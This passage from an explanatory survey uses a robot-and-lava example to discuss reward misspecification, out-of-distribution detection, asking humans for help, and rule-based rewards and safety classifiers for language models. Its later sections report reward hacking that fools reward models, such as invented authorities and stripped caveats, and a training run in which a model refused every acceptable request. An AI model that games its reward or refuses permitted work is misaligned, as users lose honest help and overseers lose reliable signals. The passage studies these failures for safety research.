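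Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that OOD detection is learnable, even with no preset limit on how many samples the algorithm can collect. Any finite set of samples is consistent with infinitely many divisions between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and no single detector works for all of them.

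Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known size τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm then accepts an input only if every division consistent with the samples makes it familiar, which in practice means accepting whatever lies within τ of a training sample. The detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the samples cover more of the familiar region. If that region is also limited in size, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many samples are enough.

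Lava in the four-channel example lies about 1.1 from the average target reading. This rule would keep Rob out of the lava if every unknown terrain read at least 0.5 away from anything the known terrains produce, but Alice can't be sure of that for terrain she has never seen. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors do better than the theory implies because real data and benchmarks happen to have helpful properties. Good results on a benchmark with well-separated categories may therefore be weak evidence that a detector would catch a hazard that looks like a path.

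### What a rejected input should be worth

Once a detector has rejected a cell, the planner still needs a reward for it. A reward of zero is often not neutral. With Alice's first rewards of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, zero is higher than either, so Rob would favour routes through unfamiliar terrain. With her later rewards of +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, zero lies between the two, and Rob would cross lava to avoid grass.

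Giving an unknown category the lowest reward in the table is safer, but it treats lava as no worse than grass. On the first scale, Rob would still cross one cell of lava to avoid four cells of dirt. A large penalty prevents this, but it also makes Rob detour around every false alarm.

For a planner that maximises expected reward, the correct value is an average,

r(rejected) = h × r(lava) + (1 − h) × r(ordinary ground),

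where h is the share of rejected cells that really are lava. Suppose the detector rejects 90 per cent of lava cells and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, lava is worth −10 and ordinary ground is worth about zero. If lava covers 5 per cent of the map, as in Lavaland, then 49 per cent of rejected cells are lava and the average is −4.9. If lava covers 0.1 per cent, fewer than 2 per cent of rejected cells are lava and the average is about −0.2, the same as grass.

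The right default thus depends on how common hazards are, which Alice doesn't know when she writes the table. Cautious planning would use a lower default, with the drawbacks already described. Under inverse reward design, the default is another uncertain weight, and Rob can plan for a range of values.

A penalty is also useful only if Rob can go somewhere else. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, trained a simulated two-legged walker and then made its torso three or five times heavier. Simple density models reliably distinguished the altered conditions from the original ones, but adding penalties for unfamiliar states during planning did not solve the control problem. A penalty discourages the current plan without showing which movement would work better. A separate correction for each kind of change, learned from experience of that change, did help. Rob has an easier problem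 because he can usually drive round the lava, whereas the walker could not avoid the added weight. But on a narrow path with lava on both sides, or after he has already driven onto it, he would be in much the same position as the walker.

### Avoiding unfamiliar terrain on real robots

Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, put a density score and a default penalty into a working navigation system. Their robots learn from their own driving how much traction each kind of terrain gives. Traction is the ratio of the speed the robot achieves to the speed it commands, so a robot stuck in a bush has a traction of zero. A neural network predicts a range of possible tractions from the height and category of the nearby ground. A second network, a normalising flow, estimates the density p of the first network's internal features. The confidence score is

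g = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min),

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest densities in the training data. A negative score means that the terrain is less typical than anything the robot trained on. An operator who wants more caution can raise the limit above zero, so that the robot also avoids the rarer kinds of training terrain.

Cai and colleagues trained the system on data from one forest and tested it in a simulation built from another, on two routes chosen to cross its most unfamiliar parts. They made ten runs per route at each limit. Avoiding terrain below the limit raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent, and nearly every run succeeded with a limit of 0.75. Stricter limits also made the journeys longer.

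The researchers compared two defaults for rejected terrain. One set its predicted traction to zero, so the robot got stuck there in the planner's simulations, and the other added a large penalty. Success rates were similar, but the robot arrived sooner with the penalty because the planner found routes round the terrain more easily. With zero traction, the simulated robot stopped moving, which gave the planner little information about which way to turn.

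The outdoor trials used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which had trained on five minutes of walking. The test area had much taller vegetation than the training area, and the density score marked it as unfamiliar. Without the score, Spot tended to get stuck and needed a person to steer it out. When it used the score to avoid the marked terrain, it needed no help and reached its goals faster. These results from a real robot are encouraging, but they come from only three round trips, and tall plants are a much milder hazard than lava.

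EVORA would also have trouble with lava because it computes its density score after the terrain has been classified. The traction network receives heights and labels, and the labels come from an image classifier with 24 fixed categories. If that classifier labels flat lava as dirt, the network receives the same input as it would for flat dirt, and the density score marks the ground as familiar. Information like that in channel four is discarded before the detector runs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on this classifier and may fail where the surroundings look too different from training. A detector for Rob would have to use the raw readings, or at least features that have not yet been reduced to a fixed set of categories.

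In *Trinity*, Müller, Boerdijk and colleagues (2026) use a network that keeps named categories for things like trees and buildings but divides the ground into unnamed regions by appearance alone. They point out that a category such as soil has no fixed meaning for a robot, since a dirt path that is easy to drive on when dry can become impassable mud after rain. Such a network could give lava its own region even if nobody had planned for lava. Rob would still need a reward for that region, either from driving there or from a person.

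### Naming categories in words

A person can name a category and state a preference about it in one sentence. *OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026) takes a satellite image and an instruction such as "go over the trail, but avoid the puddle" and produces a map of travel costs, without training for the task.

A language model lists the categories in the instruction, adds a default set, and marks each category as a line, like a road, or an area, like a lake. CLIPSeg, a model that finds the parts of an image that match a phrase, then scores every pixel for every category. A pixel joins a line category if its score exceeds 0.4 and an area category if it exceeds 0.8, because thin features get weaker scores. A third model sharpens the edges. The language model then writes a short program that assigns the costs and can include conditions, such as preferring grass unless it borders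 a building. An ordinary route planner then uses these costs to choose a route.

OVERSEEC gives pixels that belong to no category on the list the highest cost found anywhere on the map. This is a sensible default for unknown ground, but the size of the penalty depends on the rest of the map. If the worst named terrain is wet lawn, unlisted lava gets the same cost as wet lawn. This is the same rule as the lowest-reward rule described earlier, and it has the same weakness.

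Rana and colleagues measure how well a route follows the instruction by ranking the categories by preference. Each pixel on the route adds its rank minus one to the score, so a road pixel (rank 1) adds 0 and a building pixel (rank 5) adds 4. They compared OVERSEEC with two versions that replace CLIPSeg with a segmentation model trained on a fixed list of categories. The table gives a typical score from 50 routes on each map, and lower is better. The last column gives the planner's score with hand-drawn labels.

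| Map | OVERSEEC | Fixed list, SegFormer | Fixed list, DINO | Hand-drawn labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar region 1 | 2,379.9 | 2,424.6 | 2,613.3 | 889.2 |
| Familiar region 2 | 2,118.2 | 1,923.8 | 2,214.2 | 634.3 |
| New region, known categories | 1,573.8 | 2,044.4 | 4,372.4 | 249.1 |
| New region, new category | 1,881.5 | 2,949.7 | 3,103.8 | 473.7 |

In the last row, the instruction mentioned a baseball field, which the fixed-list versions had no category for. OVERSEEC's regret was 36 per cent lower than that of the better fixed-list version. It was already 23 per cent lower in a new region where every category was known, so not all of the gain comes from the open list. CLIPSeg trained on far more varied images and handles a change of scenery better. On the second familiar map, a fixed list did better than OVERSEEC. With the new category, OVERSEEC's regret was about four times the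 planner's regret with correct labels, so recognition remained the main source of error.

The baseball field was a mild test in one respect, because it ranked only one place below grass and a system that confused the two lost only one point per pixel. In a second study, three people drew the routes they would take under each instruction, and one of the new categories was an electricity pylon. OVERSEEC uses the category's name to find the object and the rest of the instruction to set its value. When it was told to avoid the pylon, its routes averaged about 16 pixels from the routes people drew for that instruction and about 173 pixels from the routes they drew when the robot could pass underneath.

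Alice could add lava by typing one word, without the labelling and retraining that TerrainNet needed for snow, but somebody still has to think of the word. The outdoor robot in *Sem-NaVAE* (Olguín and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2026) also uses CLIPSeg. It has a list of eight categories, including pavement (cost 0), grass (2) and walls (3), and each pixel takes the cost of the category that matches best. The robot reached its goal in 90 per cent of test runs, but it treated sand as pavement until the researchers added "sand" to the list. After that, it avoided sand if they raised its cost.

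An open vocabulary therefore gives no protection by itself. The list of categories is finite at any moment, and a rule that always picks the best match turns it back into a closed-set classifier. OVERSEEC's confidence thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 allow "none of these" as a result, but an unknown category can still score above them. If a narrow stream of lava scores just over 0.4 for "trail", it becomes one of the most favoured routes on the map.

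Alice could lengthen the list in advance by asking a language model to name as many ground hazards as possible. This would probably add lava, which is rare on garden paths but common in text. It would help less with hazards that nobody has described, or that CLIPSeg cannot recognise from their names.

### Matching new things by purpose

GIFT, which matched modelling clay to a paintbrush based on the purpose of the demonstrations, does not require the user to list new categories. Amin and colleagues infer the purpose by having a language model compare the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes. They leave the learned reward function R unchanged. A mapping f assigns each new object to a training object or to the "distractor" class, and the reward for a new trajectory ξ′ is R(f(ξ′)).

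GIFT can carry a penalty over to a new object. If a person steers a coffee cup away from a laptop, a simple learner may learn only to avoid laptops. GIFT can infer that liquids should stay away from things that water would damage, and so treat a tablet the same way as the laptop. The earlier preference tests used over 50 unseen objects, with 250 pairs of trajectories per scene. The methods that GIFT beat included a language model that was not given the purpose. In trials with a real robot arm, GIFT's rewards also favoured packing the clay and putting away a valuable phone.

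Its weak point is the distractor class. The language model is instructed to use this class when it cannot find a strong match, and also when an object is irrelevant to what the user wants. Suppose Alice's demonstrations show Rob driving round the lawn, and the model infers that she wants to protect her plants. It could sensibly map a flower bed to grass, and Rob would avoid the flower bed. Lava is not a plant, so the model classes it as a distractor rather than as grass. Lava then has no effect on the reward, and Rob takes the short cut through it.

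Amin and colleagues count an error when the model matches an irrelevant object to a training object or treats a relevant one as a distractor. By this standard, if the purpose of the task is to protect plants, classifying lava as a distractor is correct. An object can be irrelevant to a task's purpose and still be harmful, but demonstrations in a garden without lava give the model no basis for distinguishing irrelevant objects from harmless ones. Inferring the purpose more accurately might even make the problem worse, because a narrow, accurate purpose leaves out more hazards than a vague one.

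Their guarantee does not cover this case either. It states that, if the reward changes smoothly with similarity,

|R(f(ξ′)) − R(ξ′)| ≤ L × Σ (1 − K),

where L limits how fast the reward can change, K is the similarity between each new state and its match, and the sum runs over the steps. For a distractor K is 0, so the bound is at its loosest. More importantly, it compares the mapped reward with the learned reward applied directly to the new objects, and that learned reward was arbitrary for lava in the first place. Neither side of the comparison involves what Alice wants.

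OVERSEEC assigns the highest cost on the map to things that match nothing, whereas GIFT in effect ignores them. Each choice suits its setting, because a vehicle can usually drive round a strange patch of ground, while a robot arm that avoided every irrelevant object on a crowded table could hardly move. Rob drives on open ground, so OVERSEEC's default suits him better.

GIFT could keep its advantage and avoid much of this risk if the language model also had to assess, separately from the purpose, whether each unmatched object might harm the robot or anyone nearby. Most language models can identify lava as dangerous. For uncertain cases, Amin and colleagues suggest that a future version could measure its uncertainty and query the user further.

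## Getting more information from the designer

A cautious planner avoids both lava and gold, but Alice could tell Rob which is which with a single answer. Her time is limited, so Rob has to choose his questions well, and he has to ask about lava before he drives onto it.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

Suppose Rob sees a glowing patch of ground that is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. The standard measure of his uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

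H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Rob's uncertainty about the patch is 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer will reduce this uncertainty:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the true reward).

The first term is Rob's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if he already knew her true reward, and it comes from mistakes and arbitrary choices.

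| Question | First term | Second term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the patch or go round? Alice is always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but she is right nine times in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Dirt or grass? Rob already knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which of two equally good dirt paths? | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the second term, Rob would value the question about the two paths as highly as the one about the patch, even though Alice could only answer the question about the paths at random.

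Suppose Alice is right nine times in ten and tells Rob to cross. The mean value of the patch rises to +8, so a planner that uses the mean will cross. But a planner that uses the worst of ten samples still has a 65 per cent chance of drawing at least one in which the patch is lava. After three such answers with independent errors, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. A very cautious planner therefore needs more answers before it is likely to cross.

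Information gain also doesn't measure how much an answer matters. If Rob is 98 per cent sure that a patch is harmless, a reliable answer gives him only 0.14 bits on average. Finding out whether grass is worth −3 or −4 could give him a full bit without changing any of his routes. For rare but serious hazards, Rob should also consider how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### Comparing rewards that Alice would not have written

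*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends IRD using expected information gain. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a flight-buying assistant that favours low prices and penalises stops. In training, the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. But the designer has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, so the assistant later buys one. IRD cannot recover this penalty, because the designer's reward is evidence only about which training flight she considers best.

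The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She prefers the $7 flight to both, but by choosing the $8 flight she shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

In each round, the method finds a small set of reward functions with a high expected gain, the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in training, and the method updates the posterior with the IRD formula. Using a small set removes two difficulties with ordinary IRD. The normalising constant covers only a few reward functions, and the agent doesn't have to guess which reward functions the designer could have written, because it chose the options itself. In another kind of question, the designer adjusts the weights of one or a few features while the others stay fixed.

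Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on a 10-by-10 grid of hot and cold objects, with 20 features in each. They planned with the average of the posterior and measured regret in 100 new environments. Even with randomly chosen questions, small sets led to lower regret than full IRD after as few as five answers. Choosing questions by information gain worked substantially better than choosing them at random. The method could also infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features from questions about linear rewards. But when they wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior became confident and regret stayed high.

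A simulated designer gave all the answers, and its error rate matched the one the inference assumed. A more basic limitation for Rob is that every question concerns behaviour in the training environment. Rewards that differ only in their weight on lava lead to the same behaviour there, so asking Alice to choose between them gives Rob no information. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this, with Lavaland as their example, and suggest designing new environments to ask about.

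### Asking about new maps

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* takes the environments from deployment. The agent stores the maps it encounters until it has a batch, then asks the same question about each map. It updates its posterior after every answer, carries the result over to the next batch, and plans cautiously throughout.

On 12-by-12 grids, the method identified the true reward after 10 to 30 simulated answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. With a single training map, the agent needed about 50 answers to come close to the true reward and never fully identified it. In another test, each new batch contained features that had been zero on all earlier maps, as lava was for Rob. The agent needed about 40 answers, only slightly more than when every feature was present from the start.

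This is the most direct evidence that an agent can learn a missing weight by asking questions, but the test left out part of Rob's problem. The agent's feature list already had a place for each new feature, so the agent only had to learn the weight. It also asks questions only after collecting a batch, by which time Rob may have driven past lava several times. Until then, his safety depends on the cautious planner, which in some of the tests stayed near its starting point instead of going to the goal.

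Alice could also write a separate reward for each new map, as people did in the studies by Ratner and colleagues. If Rob brings back a map with lava on it, her new reward has to work only on that map. Her earlier rewards still provide the evidence about grass and dirt, and she doesn't have to check that a new number leaves the old routes unchanged.

In follow-up studies with a wider range of grid maps, Ratner and colleagues found that separate design reduced time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent on average, smaller savings than in their two main studies. Its advantage was largest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two terrains, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, people had to weigh everything at once under both. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

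Easy maps can also be less informative. If many rewards produce the desired route, Alice will find one quickly, but her choice rules out few alternatives. In these studies, maps on which fewer rewards worked led to lower regret afterwards. A useful lava map would therefore put the lava where avoiding it requires a detour, so that the route depends on the weight the reward gives to lava.

### Labels for a success classifier

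When the reward comes from a classifier, Alice can correct the classifier directly. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm whose reward was the logarithm of the probability of success that a classifier gave to a camera image. A robot with such a reward tends to find images that the classifier misclassifies as successes, for the same reason that Rob's planner finds false targets.

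At fixed intervals, the robot showed a person the image that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and asked whether the task was done. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the common alternative of asking about the image on which the classifier is least certain, because the classifier doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. The robot seeks out high scores, so the errors that matter are high scores for images in which the task isn't done.

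Each task started with 80 images of success. The experiments compared asking questions with a second safeguard, which trains the classifier to treat the images the robot collects as failures. The table gives the success rate over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Neither safeguard | Questions only | Automatic failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
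| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The robot asked about only one image in every 250 or 500, so a few well-chosen labels made a large difference. On the bookshelf task, however, the labels helped only when combined with the other safeguard.

This kind of question would deal with Rob's attraction to lava better than with his indifference to it. If Alice says that a lava cell is not the target, Rob has no reason to seek it out. But dirt and grass aren't the target either, so he may still cross lava on his way. The arm also asked about states it had already reached, which was acceptable because a badly placed book does no lasting harm. Rob would have to ask before he reached the lava, by sending Alice a picture taken from a distance.

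### Teaching a missing feature

All of these questions assume that the robot can represent what the person cares about. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop. The owner pushes the arm away, but the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop, so no change to its weights explains the push well.

The robot detects this by estimating β, which here measures how consistent the person's correction is with any reward built from the robot's existing features. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. Otherwise, it stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature. To do this, she places the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several directions and heights.

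Each such movement, called a feature trace, provides many comparisons. If the feature φ should fall steadily along the trace, every earlier position s should have a higher value than every later position s′. To allow for unsteady hands, the model gives this ordering a probability of

e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′)).

A trace with 20 positions gives 190 ordered pairs, so a few traces are enough to train a small neural network. The robot adds the network's output to its feature list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to set the weight.

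Bobu and colleagues compared this with learning a reward from complete demonstrations and raw input. With the same number of traces as demonstrations, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data they tried. This is probably because a system learning from demonstrations has to work out what matters and how much at once, and demonstrations seldom include bad states. However, an expert supplied the traces, and the researchers found it cumbersome to teach features that change abruptly, as at the edge of lava.

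With this method, Rob could learn a lava feature from his raw readings, including channel four, even if his original reward used only the three labels. But the process starts with a correction from Alice, so she has to be watching and stop him in time.

More recent work tries to find the gap without waiting for a correction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses statistical patterns in demonstrations to detect features that the person has not shown clearly enough. The robot names these features and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than asking random questions or passively collecting more data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the same kind of detection but assumes that a list of candidate features is available, and lava might not be on it. *Flexible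 Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people add missing features through spoken or written corrections and uses demonstrations to set the weights. This suits lava well because Alice can name it much more easily than she can demonstrate it.

### Agents that ask for help

A robot can also ask what to do instead of what something is worth. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. Trial and error can't solve this, because the agent may never recover from its first trial.

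In one approach, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what she would do in the current state. The agent follows a default algorithm in familiar states and asks when a state is too far from those it knows. Its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the rate at which it asks both provably approach zero over time. This holds even when mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same state twice.

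The proof requires a distance measure under which nearby states call for similar actions. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions n grows. The bound on the total shortfall grows with time T roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), so halving the average shortfall takes 2²ⁿ⁺² times as long. That is about a thousand times as long for Rob's four channels and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as long for the 50 numbers in Lavaland. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that Rob would become self-sufficient within his working life.

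In experiments, agents often ask for help too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run right and would jump over a coin in the middle. It collected more coins when it could ask for help whenever it was unsure which action to take, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as using an anomaly detector to decide when to ask.

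Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask. A controller given the raw image asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A controller given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent) than when it was not (13.4 per cent). The agent apparently had no internal representation of the coin, since it had never needed one. Similarly, if a network discards channel four, Rob has no basis for asking about lava.

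*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found the same difficulty in a wider comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random was again among the strongest methods. It suits tasks where help at almost any moment improves the result, but it would be a poor safeguard against lava. If Rob asks at a random tenth of his steps, he has a 90 per cent chance of not asking at the step that takes him into the lava.

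*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence with real people. Twenty participants supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they also checked the objects it had detected. The robot had learned from simulated missions to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to work. With this learned policy, it explored 678 square metres on average, compared with 596 when it used fixed rules such as asking after it had stood still for 12 seconds. It also asked 10.7 times per session instead of 17, and participants reported a lower workload.

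The learned rule reduces wasted questions, but it defines needing help as not making progress. If Rob mistakes lava for dirt, he will predict good progress up to the edge of the lava, so he won't ask. He needs a separate trigger for unfamiliar ground, such as the detectors described earlier, though they also miss some hazards.

### What Alice can answer

Even a timely question may get a poor answer. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 37 per cent of the robot's requests under the learned rule led either to no intervention or to one that was not followed by measurable progress. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a real designer, unlike its simulated one, does not know the true reward and would find it very hard to judge a reward function from its weights, so it suggests showing her the resulting routes.

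The value of an answer falls quickly as it becomes less reliable. If Alice is right six times in ten about the glowing patch, her answer gives Rob only 0.03 bits, and he would need at least 19 such answers to learn as much as he would from one answer if she were right nine times in ten. Even that assumes her errors are independent. If she mistakes a thin crust over hot lava for solid rock, she will give the same wrong answer every time.

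Rob also has to show Alice the camera image and mark the part he doesn't recognise. If he instead shows her a map drawn from his classifier's labels, the lava appears on it as dirt, and she will approve the route. She didn't think of lava when she wrote the reward, but she would know what to say about it once she saw it.

Some terrain will be as new to Alice as it is to Rob, so he should let her answer that she doesn't know. If he insists on a choice, and she guesses at random while he assumes she is right nine times in ten, his confidence in the answer she picks will rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

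## Classifier-based rewards in language model training

Developers of chat models often combine the two kinds of reward that Alice chose between. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score higher. The reward model takes the whole text as input, so it resembles a raw-observation reward. Developers can add classifier-based terms to this score, such as a penalty for harmful content or for cheating on a programming task.

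### The combined reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a version that OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used since it launched GPT-4. For a prompt p and a reply c, the reward is

R(p, c) = R_pref(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c).

R_pref is the learned preference score. Most of the features φᵢ are probabilities from a second language model, the grader, which judges whether simple statements about the reply are true, such as "contains a short apology" or "complies with the request". The weights wᵢ are fitted to synthetic replies so that the total ranks better replies above worse ones.

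A written policy defines "better" in four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) by specifying whether the model should refuse, decline with sympathy or comply. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. When people judged the results, the trained model avoided disallowed content 97 per cent of the time and answered 97 per cent of acceptable requests, compared with 100 and 85 per cent for a model trained on human safety comparisons.

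The preference data also had gaps. In the first run with human comparisons, the model refused every acceptable request in the test because too few comparisons ranked an answer above a refusal.

### A harm missing from the list

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that a real product would need a longer list of areas than their four. Suppose a user asks for a private person's home address, and the model supplies it correctly. None of the four areas covers privacy, so under the policy this is an ordinary request that the model should answer.

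The numbers in this example are invented. The learned score is 2 for a full answer and 0.5 for a refusal. When the policy calls for a refusal, the rules subtract 4 for complying and add 1 for refusing. When it calls for an answer, they add 1 for complying and subtract 2 for refusing.

| Request | Total for answering | Total for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal advice (listed) | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
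| Private address (not listed) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 |

The learned score alone is 1.5 points higher for giving out the address, and the rules widen the gap to 4.5. This widening corresponds to lava labelled as target. A reward that only subtracts penalties for listed harms would leave the gap at 1.5, which corresponds to lava labelled as dirt.

The learned score offers little protection in this setup. Mu and colleagues trained it on helpfulness comparisons that included no unsafe requests. When they tested it on requests the model should refuse, it did not separate ideal refusals from replies with disallowed content. A score trained on broader human comparisons might penalise the address if the people making them had seen something similar.

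### Where the comparison with raw observations breaks down

The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum, r = w·h, where h is the list of features that the network computes from the prompt and the reply. If the two replies in every training pair have the same value for some feature, the data do not determine that feature's weight, as with the weight on channel four.

But unlike a raw sensor reading, h depends on features that the network has usually learned from a huge amount of text before anyone trains it on preferences. Rob's regression had no such background knowledge. The text describes many harms that the comparisons leave out, so a new harm may share features with a familiar one. Mu and colleagues found that training a model on helpfulness data that contained nothing about safety still made it safer. They suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may be correlated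 with safety.

Unlike Alice's classifier, this one also has this background. A language model used as a grader reads the same text as the reward model and may well detect that a reply reveals someone's address. It adds no penalty because nobody asked it about privacy. Adding that question is much easier than adding a new sensor.

### Fixed lists and written policies

Many safety classifiers learn a fixed list of harms in training. The Llama Guard models from Meta, for example, began with six categories and later used 13, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Newer classifiers read a written policy each time they run, so an operator can add a rule without retraining. *SingGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches, with a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk that operators can shorten or extend while the system is in use.

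This flexibility makes the task harder. *LPG* (2026) points out that the model has to read a possibly long policy, find the clauses that apply and reach a verdict, whereas a fixed-list classifier is fast and decisive.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured two models that judge inputs against the policies they are given. The larger one applied every policy correctly on 46.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model it was built from. A single wrong verdict makes the whole input count as a failure. For instance, a model with 93 per cent accuracy on each of ten policies, and independent errors, would score about the same as the larger model.

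OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform policy-reading models. Its announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, recommends policy-reading models when developers have too few examples of a risk to train a good classifier, as is usual with a new harm. These models are also slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version checks. If those classifiers miss a new kind of harm, the internal version never receives it, even if its policy covers that harm.

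### Accuracy on held-out harms

A classifier can recognise some harms that were absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested this with a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The researchers removed all training examples of four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting model with one trained on the full set. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts caught.

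| Topic | Topic in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The pattern probably reflects how much each topic resembles those that remained in the training data. The data still included another category about harm from misinformation, and cyberattacks have something in common with fraud. Copying a protected text has little in common with any of the remaining topics. The model's task was also easier because "unsafe" was a valid answer for all four topics, whereas Alice's classifier had no such general label and had to name the harm.

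Results for images are less encouraging. *SafeVision* (2025) tested classifiers on eight new categories, including gambling, guns and cults, and gave each one a written policy and four text examples. Two specialised safety models did much worse than general-purpose models, which suggests that training on a fixed list can weaken a model's ability to follow a new rule. SafeVision's own model, trained on more varied questions, did about as well as the general-purpose models.

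*ProGuard* (2025) tested whether safety models can tell when a harm is missing from the list of categories they are given. It deleted half the categories from each list and asked the models whether each unsafe item belonged to any that remained. Most models struggled. ProGuard's own model did significantly better, but the paper still describes the task as highly challenging.

In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), whether an image is acceptable depends on the policy, and some policies are absent from training. One earlier specialised model averaged 52.5 out of 100 across this and two other benchmarks. Text models may do better. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that its largest model had the highest average score of the models it compared on a mix of standard safety tests and unseen rules.

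Each of these studies was written by a team presenting its own model or method, so the poor scores reported for competing models deserve some caution. The weaknesses that developers report in their own models are more convincing.

### Kinds of hacking that fool reward models

Reward models miss some kinds of flaws more than others, even when no harm category is missing from training. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs of replies and covers 13 kinds of reward hacking. Each pair contains a good reply and a flawed one that looks similar. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the good replies and a language model inserted one flaw into each, such as an invented authority. The flawed versions were about as long as the originals, so a preference for longer replies cannot explain the results. The other pairs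 come from an existing benchmark.

The researchers tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs and counted how often each gave the good reply the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives results for five of the models. "Hedge stripping" means removing appropriate caveats.

| Reward model | All 13 kinds | Hedge stripping | One kind of false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
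| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 68% | 71% | 34% |
| GRM, 3 billion | 74% | 21% | 44% |
| FsfairX, 8 billion | 72% | 40% | 84% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 84% | 63% | 85% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 80% | 77% | 98% |

GRM has a better average than FsfairX but scores the reply without caveats higher nearly four times in five. A language model trained on GRM's score would probably learn to sound more certain than it should. The average does not show this problem, and larger models are not reliably better, since the largest did not have the best average.

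Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models. For the three or four kinds of legal hacking on which each model did worst, they found the directions in h that separate flawed replies from good ones, then reduced the influence of those directions on w. Accuracy on the repaired kinds rose by an average of 21 percentage points. Liu and colleagues state that accuracy on the other kinds improved for all eight models, but their table shows gains for five models and losses for three, with an average gain of about one point. The repair needs examples of the hacks it targets and does little for other kinds. They did not train a language model with the repaired rewards.

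### Detecting cheating

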